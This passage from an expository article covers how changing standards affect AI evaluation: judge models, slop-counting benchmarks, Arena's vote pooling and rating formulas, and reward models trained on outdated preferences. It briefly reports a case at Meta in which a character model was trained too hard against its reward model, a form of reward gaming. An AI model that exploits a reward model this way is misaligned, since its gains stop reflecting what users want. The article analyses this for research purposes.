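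TasteBench's design includes a more ambitious way to recover an old standard, which is to tell judges to apply the taste of a named era or social group. A poster might be good by the standards of 2000 and poor by those of the 2020s. The same pair would appear with no era named, with the correct era and with a misleading one. A model that followed the instruction should do best with the correct era. Wu and colleagues prepared ten such sets, but no expert labelled them and no model was tested on them.

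Even if models followed the instructions, the gold labels would record what present-day experts believe people used to like, and those experts can be wrong. In Underwood and Sellers' study of nineteenth-century poetry, students and professors who study the period identified the reviewed volumes only 64% of the time, although they saw just single pages. A better test would use verdicts that people recorded at the time, such as old reviews or competition results.

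### Where experts agree

A panel's average score doesn't show whether its members share a standard. Hopkins and colleagues found that 28 creative professionals agreed more about whether work followed the brief than about its appeal. They also compared agreement at different stages of a project. For advertising images, agreement on the ranking (Kendall's W) rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for final edits, while the share of comments that mentioned typography rose from 3% to about 34%. For landing pages, agreement fell, and people explained their final choices by personal preference. Experts seem to agree when they can check the remaining differences between works.

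Evaluators disagreed about one image of jewellery advertising. One called it "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. The scores for its visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. A stored average of about 2.5 would make the image seem mediocre, even though some professionals liked it and others didn't.

Agreement on scores for a single model's outputs was also low. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was below 0.4 in 52 of the 60 combinations of model, field and stage, and below zero in 12. This may be partly because one model's outputs are often similar in quality, which leaves evaluators few differences to agree on. Each figure is also uncertain because there were so few evaluators.

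The makers of a panel benchmark should keep each person's votes and keep the criteria separate. If a later panel disagrees with the stored average, the individual votes can show whether its verdict is new or was already a minority view. Written reasons can also show that people have started to care about something else. Hopkins and colleagues collected 5,940 pairwise choices and 3,675 written responses, but the description of their public dataset lists 3,174 choices and 2,247 written explanations, so later researchers can reanalyse only what is in the public files.

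They also need to know which stage a verdict concerned. No model led at all three stages in any field. On landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won most often for first ideas and final edits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won most often for mockups. A label for the best first idea would poorly predict the best finished page, even if both were judged on the same day.

### Can connoisseurship be written down?

*Mise en Place for Taste*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that trying to write down a cultural standard is a mistake. Its example is *The Monet Cookbook*. Monet hosted the meals, found the ingredients and appreciated the food, but his household cooks prepared it. Recipes can record what the cooks did but can't pass on Monet's judgement of the result.

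The paper calls the opposing view the specification thesis, the belief that people can write cultural competence down and spread it widely. It traces this belief to the nineteenth century and argues that French food writing shows where it fails. A connoisseur's judgement comes from training, depends on the situation and on relationships, and can't be handed over in writing. Cookbook authors therefore write "to taste" where they leave a decision to a competent cook at the moment of cooking. The paper recommends that evaluators do the same. They would create the conditions for good judgement, much as a kitchen prepares before cooking starts (*mise en place*), instead of checking outputs against a rubric.

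Criteria drift supports part of this argument, since the editor with 200 stories learned what to look for only by reading them. The cookbooks are weaker evidence. An author may write "salt to taste" because diners want different amounts, not because the right amount is impossible to state. Hopkins and colleagues' evaluators differed in this way about the jewellery image. Neither a rubric nor a better connoisseur can settle such differences, because there is no single right answer.

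The best reply, though, is that a benchmark can preserve a connoisseur's judgement without putting it into words. Underwood and Sellers' program learned to predict fairly well which poets reviewers would notice, using the reviewers' choices but not their explanations. If a model can predict a critic's next verdict from past ones, it has stored something useful about the critic's taste, even if neither the critic nor the model can produce an explicit rule.

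Leaving each decision to a competent person also makes it harder to compare years. A competent person in 2028 may have different taste from one in 2026, and may come from a different school. Good conditions for judgement don't solve this, because they improve each verdict only by the standard of its own date.

To support the reply, a model that learned from a critic should predict that critic's verdicts on new works about as accurately as the critic would repeat them after a break. If it does so only for the kinds of work it learned from, the connoisseurship argument still applies when AI systems produce something new, which is the case that matters most to a benchmark.

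### Judge models

A pinned judge model has a fixed version and fixed instructions. Its preferences come from its training text and the human choices its developers used to train it. Those preferences don't change as work improves, fashions shift or the model judges more works. Unlike a set of gold labels, the model can judge works made after it was trained.

Nobody chose the standard that a judge model applies. A judge released in 2025 reflects texts from many periods, the preferences of the people its developers happened to hire, and tendencies it acquired in training, so it is at best a rough record of what people liked in 2025.

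A judge model may not capture people's taste in writing well even at the start. On WritingPreferenceBench, the set of matched pairs of texts from *Beyond Correctness*, general-purpose language models chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for reward models that output only a score. The best of the 14 language models reached 68.7% on the English pairs. Reasoning at length before answering didn't reliably help, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons this way, scored 48.1%.

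Some of the errors ran in the same direction. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges chose the annotators' preferred text less than half the time, and three did so only 17.4% of the time. Judging from the percentages, there were apparently just 23 scripts, so each result is rough. But chance alone would rarely produce a score as low as 17.4%, and three such scores suggest that the judges shared a preference the annotators didn't have. Averaging several judges would not remove an error they share.

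In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge configurations, most of them newer, on 526 of these pairs. Average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. The written criteria evidently did not supply the judgement that the models lacked, which gives some support to the connoisseurship argument. However, the study tested only one rubric, and the annotators sometimes disagreed with one another, so no judge could be expected to match every label.

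### Replacing a judge

A benchmark may have to replace its judge model because companies withdraw old models, or its makers may want a better one. Two judges with similar accuracy can behave very differently. Chen, Dong and colleagues showed each pair of texts in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position twice, which means it chose a different text each time. Kimi-K2.6 did this for 10.6% of the writing pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 62.0%, though their accuracy was 55.9% and 58.4%. If a benchmark showed each pair only once, switching from Kimi to DeepSeek would let the order of the texts decide many more of its results.

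Creative Writing v3, a benchmark from the EQ-Bench series, grades each model's writing against a rubric and then computes Elo ratings, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL*. It reports a rubric score, a win rate and a rating. All three depend on the judge, so a new judge could change the leaderboard. *Rubric Curriculum RL* ran the benchmark with three different judges to make sure that its results didn't depend on one model's biases.

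Suppose such a benchmark gives model A a rubric score of 78, then replaces its judge, and the new judge gives model B a 75. B's score is 3 points lower because the new judge is harsher. When the new judge scores A's saved stories, it gives them a 71, so by its standard B is 4 points better.

The saved stories serve as frozen references, so they can correct for a harsher judge but not for one that prefers different stories. An Elo rating fitted to a mix of comparisons by the old and new judges describes neither judge's ranking, so the new judge has to repeat the old comparisons. On a leaderboard with 50 models, that means up to 1,225 pairs of models, each with several stories.

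Rescoring an archive with a saved judge model is tedious but affordable. A company can do it in a few days, which gives judge models an advantage over people, because nobody can reassemble a panel of readers as they were two years ago. The makers can also continue both series, with the old judge scoring by a fixed standard and the new one by a standard closer to the current one. They can do this indefinitely only if they have the old judge's weights, because a judge available only through a company's servers is lost when the company switches it off.

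Using a panel of judge models reduces the break in scores when one judge is replaced, but doesn't eliminate it. If a benchmark averages three judges and replaces one with a model that scores every item 6 points lower, each average falls by 2 points.

The makers also need to record exactly what they ran. *SlopBench*, a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, notes that companies reselling access to a model may compress its weights or use different default settings. In the TasteBench pilot, Wu and colleagues disclose that the results labelled InternVL3-8B came from Google's Gemma 3 12B, because the free service they had planned to use stalled. Without that disclosure, anyone who repeated the test with the real InternVL3 might have concluded that the model had changed.

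### When "more creative" stops working

A new judge can give a different kind of verdict even when the question stays the same. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each family begins with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). OLMo-2 has a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

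At each stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave the model 60 pairs, each containing a very short story and the same words in random order. They measured how often it chose the real story when asked which was "more creative" and when asked which was "better".

| Latest training stage | OLMo-2, "more creative" | Zephyr, "more creative" | OLMo-2, "better" | Zephyr, "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
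| SFT | 47% | 13% | 97% | 88% |
| DPO | 47% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Checkable tasks | 48% | no such stage | 98% | no such stage |

Both base models handled either question. After training, every model could still pick the better text but not the more creative one. Most of them fell back on the first position whatever it contained. Zephyr's SFT model instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. (A slip in their code turned the other question into "more better", but the two SFT models also passed with the correct wording.)

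No real benchmark asks judges to compare a story with scrambled words, and on pairs of real stories the same models gave varied and sometimes sensible answers. The models are also small, with 7 billion parameters each, so larger judges may not have this fault. But a benchmark that kept its question and switched its judge from one stage of a model family to the next could measure something else. The check takes little compute, and the benchmark's makers could run it on any new judge before adopting it.

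The wording of the question also changed what the judges favoured in real stories. OLMo-2's final model tended to choose longer stories when asked which was more creative, and shorter ones when asked which was better. A record of the judge's version should therefore include the exact question.

Nik Khah and Bahreini had set out to test a different worry, that training not only makes a model's own writing more predictable but might also teach the model to reward predictable writing as a judge. A benchmark with such a judge would give original work lower scores. Training did make the writing more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24 to 25% less surprising per word fragment than the base model's, and the drop for OLMo-2 was 7 to 9%.

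When asked which story was better, however, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't exclude growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Every pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for the later model's work. The result is still mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a judge's standard doesn't have to narrow along with a model's writing.

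### Counting known faults

A program that counts faults gives the same result whenever anyone runs it on the same text. *SlopBench* uses such a program to measure "slop", the stiff and repetitive prose that many readers associate with AI. It covers 18 models and 112 ordinary writing tasks, such as emails, social posts, essays and workplace messages. Each model wrote up to ten answers to each task, 19,928 texts in total.

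The benchmark counts four things: how far an answer exceeds the requested length, how often a model begins its answers to one task with the same five words, how much paragraph lengths vary, and how often 17 familiar constructions appear. The last two measures use human writing from before ChatGPT as their baseline. For repeated openings, let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that use its most common opening, averaged over tasks, and let $N$ be the number of answers per task. The score is

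$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

Subtracting $1/N$ means that a model that never repeats itself scores zero. If six of ten answers have the same opening, the score is about 56. Mistral Large scored 91.2, so on average about nine of its ten answers to a task began with the same five words.

The overall score is a weighted average of the four measures. Mistral Large had the most slop at 40.6, and Kimi K2.6 had the least at 21.1. Although the counts are exact, the ranking depends on the weights the researchers chose. They tried 500 other sets of weights, and none kept all 18 models in the same order. A few odd answers can also change a model's score a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored worst for excess length, mostly because it wrote more than 2,000 words three times for a task that asked for 25 to 70.

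To check the scores against people's judgments, the researchers showed website visitors two answers to the same task and asked which was sloppier. A good measure should give higher slop scores to models that visitors flagged more often. The correlation between the slop scores and the models' ratings from these votes was −0.115 (margin of error −0.55 to 0.37), where −1 would have meant perfect agreement. The votes were too few to be informative. In a simulation where all 18 models were equally sloppy, chance alone produced most of the spread in the visitors' ratings. The check therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ranking, and the benchmark has not yet been shown to measure what readers dislike.

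Two other checks also failed. A commercial AI detector scored all 18 texts in a small sample as 100% AI-generated. Every model scored higher than the human writers on vocabulary variety in every kind of text, so the researchers could not use a lack of variety as a sign of slop.

The list of constructions already looks partly out of date. "Delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" are among the best-known signs of AI writing, but the typical model in the benchmark used such phrases no more often than people do. Developers may have trained their models to avoid them, but *SlopBench* tested each model only once, so it can't show that their use fell. Emails and chat messages may also never have given models much reason to write "tapestry". Of the 64 combinations of construction and type of text, 33 score zero and add nothing to the comparison.

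A published list of faults tends to age in this way even if it was accurate at first. Suppose readers complain about "delve", and developers penalise the word in training. The model may write "unpack" just as often instead. Its score on the old list improves, but readers see the same habit in a different word and soon tire of it too. The score then shows only that the model avoids the faults people noticed when they wrote the list.

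Measures that don't name particular words should last longer. The count of repeated openings catches any opening a model uses too often, including one that nobody has complained about yet. But a model could still be trained to score well by varying a word or two, since "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

The human baseline ages differently. It comes from old office emails, blogs, tweets from around 2009 and chat messages from 2019 and 2020. These texts predate ChatGPT, so they don't contain habits that people pick up from AI, but they also don't reflect ordinary changes in how people write. Long dashes are almost absent from all four collections, while the models used between 1.5 and 16.5 per thousand words. *SlopBench* acknowledges that typography and the age of the texts may explain part of that gap. Measured against this baseline,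 a modern writer who uses many long dashes would resemble a model.

The benchmark's website uses a different formula from the published paper's. It compares each model with the others currently on the board, so one model scored 24.6 on a board of 18 models and 21.8 on a board of 39, though its writing was the same. The paper's formula avoids this by measuring against fixed baselines.

When a list needs new entries, its makers can score all their saved texts with both the old and new versions. If a model's score improves on the old list but not on the new one, the model has probably swapped one set of stock phrases for another.

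## Live votes and ratings that change over time

Rubrics, stored verdicts and pinned judge models all preserve a standard from the past. A benchmark's makers can instead keep collecting votes and report what people prefer now, but they then have to decide how long to keep counting each vote.

The best-known site of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It now runs separate leaderboards for text, images, video, search and code. Arena writes in its user guide that the rankings "update to reflect the latest results". Each update adds the latest votes to the earlier ones, which still count.

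### Which votes count on Arena

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the voter cast it before learning which models wrote the answers. Visitors can also pick two named models and compare them, but those votes don't affect the rankings.

Arena then filters the votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. When many people submit the same prompt, Arena keeps only a limited number of their votes, which removes about 10% of the total. It also drops conversations in which someone tried to identify a model, for example by asking its name. These are less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has excluded voters with statistically abnormal voting patterns, because it regards their votes as arbitrary. Depending on how Arena defines "abnormal", this filter could also remove people with sincere but unusual taste, including the first to adopt a new norm.

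In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. It has counted these votes since 12 May and planned to add the earlier ones gradually. The prompts in these battles are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena's rating formula corrects for both biases, but a model's score could still change that spring because the mix of prompts had changed.

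### From votes to a published rating

Arena first used online Elo, which updates ratings after every vote, giving recent votes more influence. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, replaced it with the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Elo suits chess players because their strength changes, but most language models on the site were fixed. The order of the votes should therefore not matter, and fitting Bradley–Terry to all the votes at once gave much steadier ratings.

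This argument covers changes in the models but not changes in the voters' taste, which can also make a fixed model win or lose more often.

The leaderboards are still based on the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena has published the code as *Arena-Rank*. Models that have long been on the site have many more votes than new ones, so since July 2025 LMArena has given less weight to battles that appear more frequently, regardless of their age.

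Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins a leaderboard. Arena may retire a model if the public can no longer use it, if a newer version comes out, or if several companies offer cheaper and better models. Arena removes retired models from the rankings but still uses votes on them to calculate ratings. If model A beat a retired model 70% of the time and model B beat it 60% of the time, those votes help compare A with B. Keeping these votes makes the ratings less noisy, but it also lets votes from years ago affect the ratings of current models.

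Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". The zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4-Turbo led the December 2023 ranking with 1,217 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leads an example in *Arena-Rank*, based on votes released in July 2025, with 1,124. The lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because the two calculations used different sets of models and votes.

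Another way to set the scale is to fix its centre. TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a leaderboard for synthetic speech that fits its entire vote history and centres the ratings around 1,500. Suppose the centre is the average rating of all listed voices, and three voices are rated 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600. If a new voice joins 100 points above the best of them, the average would rise by 50 points, so re-centring lowers each old voice by 50 points even if it has lost no votes.

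Ties can also make ratings depend on how harsh voters are. The 2023 method counted a tie as half a win for each model. If a site treats "both are bad" votes the same way, harsher voters will bring the ratings closer together. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner. If 20% of all votes are "both are bad", A's overall share is 58%, which gives it a lead of 56 rating points. If 40% are, its share falls to 56% and its lead to 42 points, even though voters who pick a winner still favour A just as often.

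### Separating style from the rest

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings, not because its content is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate how much these features matter by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

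Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour the longer one. Dividing the difference by the total length makes the same gap count for more between short answers. An answer of 40 tokens (word fragments) against one of 20 gives $z = 0.33$, but 520 against 500 gives 0.02. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

The computer fits the strengths and the style effects together. It can separate them because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, and A wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to 0.41 on the scale inside the exponent. If $\gamma$, estimated from votes on other pairs, is 0.9, length contributes 0.30 of the 0.41. With answers of equal length, A's expected win rate would be only about 53%.

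Style control changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed votes rather than running an experiment. A longer answer may also be better, for instance because it includes the reasoning, and the correction would then remove some credit for real quality.

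A short story's rhythm and economy are part of its quality, so a ranking of creative work that removes the effect of style may leave out much of what readers were judging. The right correction for style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena went back to using the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default on its search leaderboard, after finding that style affected votes differently there than in chat.

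A single value of $\gamma$ for all years will be wrong for each of them if taste in style changes. If voters reward long answers one year and penalise them equally the next, the pooled estimate will be close to zero, and the correction will do almost nothing in either year. Estimating $\gamma$ separately for each period would fix this and show whether voters' preference for length had changed.

### What pooling hides

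Pooling votes from different years can hide a reversal of taste. If A beats B in 70% of votes one year and 30% the next, pooling equal numbers of votes from each year gives 50%, which is wrong for both years. On the Elo scale, A's 147-point lead in the first year and 147-point deficit in the second become a tie. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval around that tie without correcting the error.

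The effect of changing standards on Arena's ratings depends on how long models stay on the site. In Chen and colleagues' data, a typical vote compared two models that were there together for about two months, too short for most norms to change much. Pooling old and new votes is riskier when a chain of old battles links current models to much older ones, or when a benchmark keeps the same stories or images in competition for years.

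The time-varying Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength for every date:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \text{ at time } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(t) - r_B(t))}}$$

Ratings that change over time can exactly represent a reversal in which work A is ahead in the first year and work B is ahead in the second. If the two works haven't changed, the reversal must come from the voters or from the conditions in which they voted.

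Strengths are harder to estimate when they can change over time. If each month's strengths were unrelated to any other month's, statisticians would have to estimate a whole ranking from that month's votes alone. They therefore usually assume that strengths change gradually, or limit how much they can change in total. The votes still measure only differences in strength, so if A gains 50 points on B, the model can't show whether voters came to like A more or B less.

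### How quickly to discount old votes

A simpler option is to keep a single strength for each item but let old votes count for less. If $T$ is the current month and $t_i$ the month of vote $i$, the computer looks for the strengths that maximise

$$\sum_i \lambda^{\,T - t_i} \log P(\text{vote } i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a vote from this month has full weight, one from last month 0.9, and one from a year ago 0.28. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the result approaches the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking. Son and colleagues use the same weighting when they train language models.

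Suppose that the same number of people vote on a pair every month, and that the record goes back a long way. The weights then add up to

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

so together the votes carry the weight of ten full months. Their average age, counting this month as zero, is $0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 9$ months. If A's share of the vote rises by one point every month, the weighted share will always equal the true share from nine months earlier, so it will be nine points too low.

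Discounting older votes faster shortens this delay but leaves fewer votes to average out chance. The table's figures are for a nearly tied pair that gets 100 votes a month. The error from the delay is calculated for the case where A's share moves by 0.2 points a month.

| Weight kept per month | Total weight, in full months | Delay, in months | Error from the delay, in points | Margin of error from chance, in points |
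|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 3.8 | ±1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1.8 | ±2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | ±3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | ±5.7 |

At this speed, 0.9 is a sensible compromise. If taste moved five times as fast, the delay alone would cause an error of nine points, and 0.8 or even 0.5 would be better. Clothing probably needs faster discounting than poetry, since a nine-month delay covers most of a 14-month epoch, the length that best fitted Amazon purchases. A site with 10,000 votes a month on each pair can also discount old votes quickly.

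The delay is easiest to notice after a sudden change. Suppose A's share of the vote drops overnight from 70% to 30%. Seven months later, a site that uses a weight of 0.9 will still show A at 49%.

Next to each model's rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow. If discounting old votes reduced the effective number of votes enough, these spreads would widen and more models would be tied. The oldest models would be affected most, because a retired model collects no new votes to replace those that have lost weight.

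### A changed norm or a changed electorate

Even a correctly dated reversal doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the mix of voters may have changed. Suppose writers choose A over B 90% of the time and programmers do so only 10% of the time. If three quarters of the voters are writers, A wins 70% of the votes. If a year later only a quarter are writers, and both groups vote as before, A wins 30%.

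Following the same voters over time can separate the two explanations, as Chen and colleagues did for harsher verdicts on Arena. Another method is to reweight the later votes so that each group counts as much as it did in the first year. In this example, giving writers three quarters of the weight brings A back to 70%, so the result changed because the mix of voters did. If A had stayed at 30%, that would have meant that preferences had changed within the groups. Reweighting works only for differences the site has recorded, so a site that doesn't ask for voters' professions can't adjust for them.

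Arena classifies prompts, and in November 2025 it introduced leaderboards for eight occupational fields, one of which is writing, literature and language. Comparing results within that field over time would reduce the effect of a growing number of coding prompts, though the group of people who submit writing prompts could still change.

The site's rules can also change who votes. Before Arena moved its video leaderboards from the chat service Discord to its own website, community members could vote on videos made from other people's prompts. In March 2026 Arena announced that only the person who wrote the prompt could now vote. Prompt writers know what they had in mind, so they may care more than other voters would about whether a video matches it.

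A site can investigate such effects by putting an older model back up for votes, as LMSYS did with GPT-4. In June 2023, a June version of OpenAI's model replaced the March version on Arena. The March version finished with a rating of 1,201, and the June version received about 1,152. LMSYS suggested that the voters or their prompts might have changed over the summer, that the comparison might be unfair because the March version had never faced the newer models, or that people might really prefer the March version. LMSYS returned the March version to the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. This makes a change in voters or prompts less likely to be the explanation, although 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of roughly 20 points on a gap of 49.

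Whether to correct for a change in who votes depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A company that wants to know what today's visitors prefer should leave the votes as they are, while someone studying whether taste has changed should hold the mix of voters constant.

### Individual voters and the pooled ranking

Even when the voters stay the same, a pooled ranking may describe few of them. If A wins 60% of the votes against B, every voter might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of voters might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model produces the same ratings in both cases, so the ratings don't show whether voters have similar tastes or form two groups with opposite tastes.

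In Garbacea and colleagues' study of 115 voters, individual Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the pooled ranking, while individual Elo ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with it. *SlopBench* reports that 57% of the Bradley–Terry correlations were near zero or negative.

A likely reason for the gap is how the two methods treat models that a voter has rarely judged. Suppose a voter preferred model A in seven of ten comparisons and model B in its only comparison. The Bradley–Terry estimate of B's strength is infinite because B has never lost, so B goes to the top of that voter's ranking unless the software limits the estimate. Elo starts all models at the same rating and adjusts their ratings a little after each vote. With a common setting, and opponents that stay at the starting rating, B gains 16 points from its win, while A gains about 40 to 65, depending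 on the order of its results. A therefore stays ahead, which seems reasonable because much more is known about it.

A single lucky win or unlucky loss can thus scramble an individual's Bradley–Terry ranking, but it has little effect on Elo ratings. The Elo correlation of 0.43 is therefore the better guide of the two, though chance still lowers it. Even if every voter had exactly the pooled taste, the correlation would be about 0.43 if taste accounted for only 18% of the variation in their individual ratings and chance for the rest ($0.43^2 \approx 0.18$).

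Splitting each voter's record in half would help separate real differences in taste from noise. If a voter's ranking from one half predicts their choices in the other half better than the pooled ranking does, that voter has a distinct taste. If the pooled ranking predicts better, the voter's record may be too short. Most visitors to a voting site would probably need to vote far more often for this test to be informative about any one of them.

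### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, criticised how Arena produced its rankings. One of its main objections was that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model, 27 in one case, and publish only the best score.

The paper also objected to the use of old votes. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the argument, past comparisons stop representing present performance as prompts change and models are retired. The paper counted 205 models that had disappeared without notice, while Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired.

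An example shows how these two changes combine. Suppose A beats B on 70% of chat prompts but only 40% of coding prompts, and 90% of prompts are for chat while both models are on the site. A wins 67% of their battles, a rating lead of 123 points. Arena then retires A, and coding grows to half of all prompts. If the two models met now, A would win 55%, a lead of only 35 points. But they never meet again, so the votes between them still reflect the larger lead, and those votes affect the ratings of every model compared through A.

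Arena disputed parts of the criticism, replying that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. The Decoder reported that the team also alleged factual errors and misleading statements, and denied that submitting several versions automatically gave a company an advantage. The team pointed out that only the version a company finally released entered the ranking. It also said it was reviewing some of the paper's recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models to show.

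LMArena has changed some of its rules. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has kept a public list of models retired from battles since 15 June 2025. Under a later LMArena policy, high-scoring models still appeared more often. In the April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with exceptions such as new or leading models. Arena states that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears.

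That last claim depends on match-up results staying the same over time. In the example, reweighting can change how much the battles between A and B count, but A will still have won 67% of them. Correcting that figure requires new votes on current prompts, or at least separate ratings for chat and code.

Arena already uses dates in some cases. If a company tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. Publishing a second ranking with a similar cut-off for every model, next to the full ranking, would show readers where old votes affect the results. This would work best for models with thousands of recent votes, and would not work for retired models.

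## Training on preferences gathered at different dates

A leaderboard's makers can drop old votes and recalculate the ranking in minutes. Developers who have trained a model on those votes have to train it again, and until they do, the model will keep writing in the style readers used to prefer. Training also exaggerates the preferences in the data, so an outdated vote can do more harm in a training set than on a leaderboard.

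### From an old choice to a trained model

Suppose a company pays people in 2023 to read pairs of short stories, one ornate and one plain, and choose one from each pair. They choose the ornate story 75% of the time. In 2025 the company collects more choices, and people choose the ornate story only 30% of the time. If the company pools all the choices, and 60% of them date from 2023, the ornate story is chosen 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 30% = 57% of the time.

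A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula will score ornate stories higher by $\ln(0.57/0.43) \approx 0.28$. As a measurement of current taste, this is wrong, but it puts the two styles close together. The developers then train a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its reference version. In the ideal solution, the probability of giving answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to

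$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away. Suppose the reference model used both styles equally often. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model would write ornate stories 57% of the time. Son and colleagues use $\tau = 0.1$ in their experiments with language models. At that value, the odds in favour of an ornate story are about 17 to 1, so the model writes one 94% of the time, for readers who would now choose the plain story 70% of the time. Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

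A model trained only on newer data would still exaggerate people's preferences, but those preferences would be current. With only the choices from 2025, the same calculation gives about one ornate story in 5,000, although 30% of choices still favour that style. Real training doesn't usually exaggerate this much, because stories differ in many ways and developers stop before reaching the ideal solution.

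Training also produces text that nobody has judged. An outdated ranking can only misplace existing stories, but training keeps pushing a model toward whatever the reward model scores highest. If readers in 2023 liked similes slightly more than readers do today, a reward model trained on their preferences might score a story with three similes in every sentence above anything in the data, even though no reader in either year would have liked it.

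*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind at Meta, in one of 15 successive versions of a model that plays invented characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team measured how often their reward model preferred each new version's answers to the previous version's. For successful versions, this figure was typically between 50% and 65% on conversations from ordinary users. For version 12 it was 70.7% on those conversations but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long trial, version 12 left the share of users who engaged almost unchanged and reduced the amount of engagement among those users by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

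The team collected new data throughout, so outdated taste probably didn't cause this failure. But the failure shows how training can magnify a reward model's errors, and outdated preferences are one source of such errors.

A reward model can also become outdated while people's taste stays the same. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes how a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's answers drift from those the reward model learned from. The paper adapts the reward model to the new answers during training, and the resulting models learned faster. However, this method applies the original preferences to the new answers, so it can't correct for a change in what people want.

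### Pooling verdicts of "acceptable"

Absolute labels cause problems even when the ranking of answers hasn't changed. For fourteen pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, voters rejected both answers 15.5% of the time in 2023 and 23.3% in 2024. A training set with equal numbers of votes from the two periods would have a rejection rate of 19.4%, which matches neither group's standard.

An error that is the same for every answer does not affect reinforcement learning, which depends only on differences in reward. But it matters when developers use a cut-off. Suppose they keep an answer as a training example only if the reward model predicts that at least 80% of people will accept it. If, for simplicity, we treat the Arena votes as verdicts on single answers, the pooled acceptance rate is 80.6% and the answers pass, but they should have failed because the rate by the 2024 standard is 76.7%.

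Chen and colleagues warn against pooling absolute labels from different periods or using them to set a fixed threshold. They add that the later labels are not necessarily the right ones, because the choice depends on whether the developers want to follow users' current expectations or aim at a fixed target.

Pooling does more harm when the answers changed along with the standard, as they usually do. Suppose a company had people judge an older model's answers in 2023 and a newer model's in 2024, and the answers were equally good. Level drift alone might again produce rejection rates of 15.5% and 23.3%. A reward model trained on these labels would wrongly learn that the newer style is worse by 7.8 points, and reinforcement learning would push the next model back toward the older style.

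One way to avoid this is to give each period its own term for strictness:

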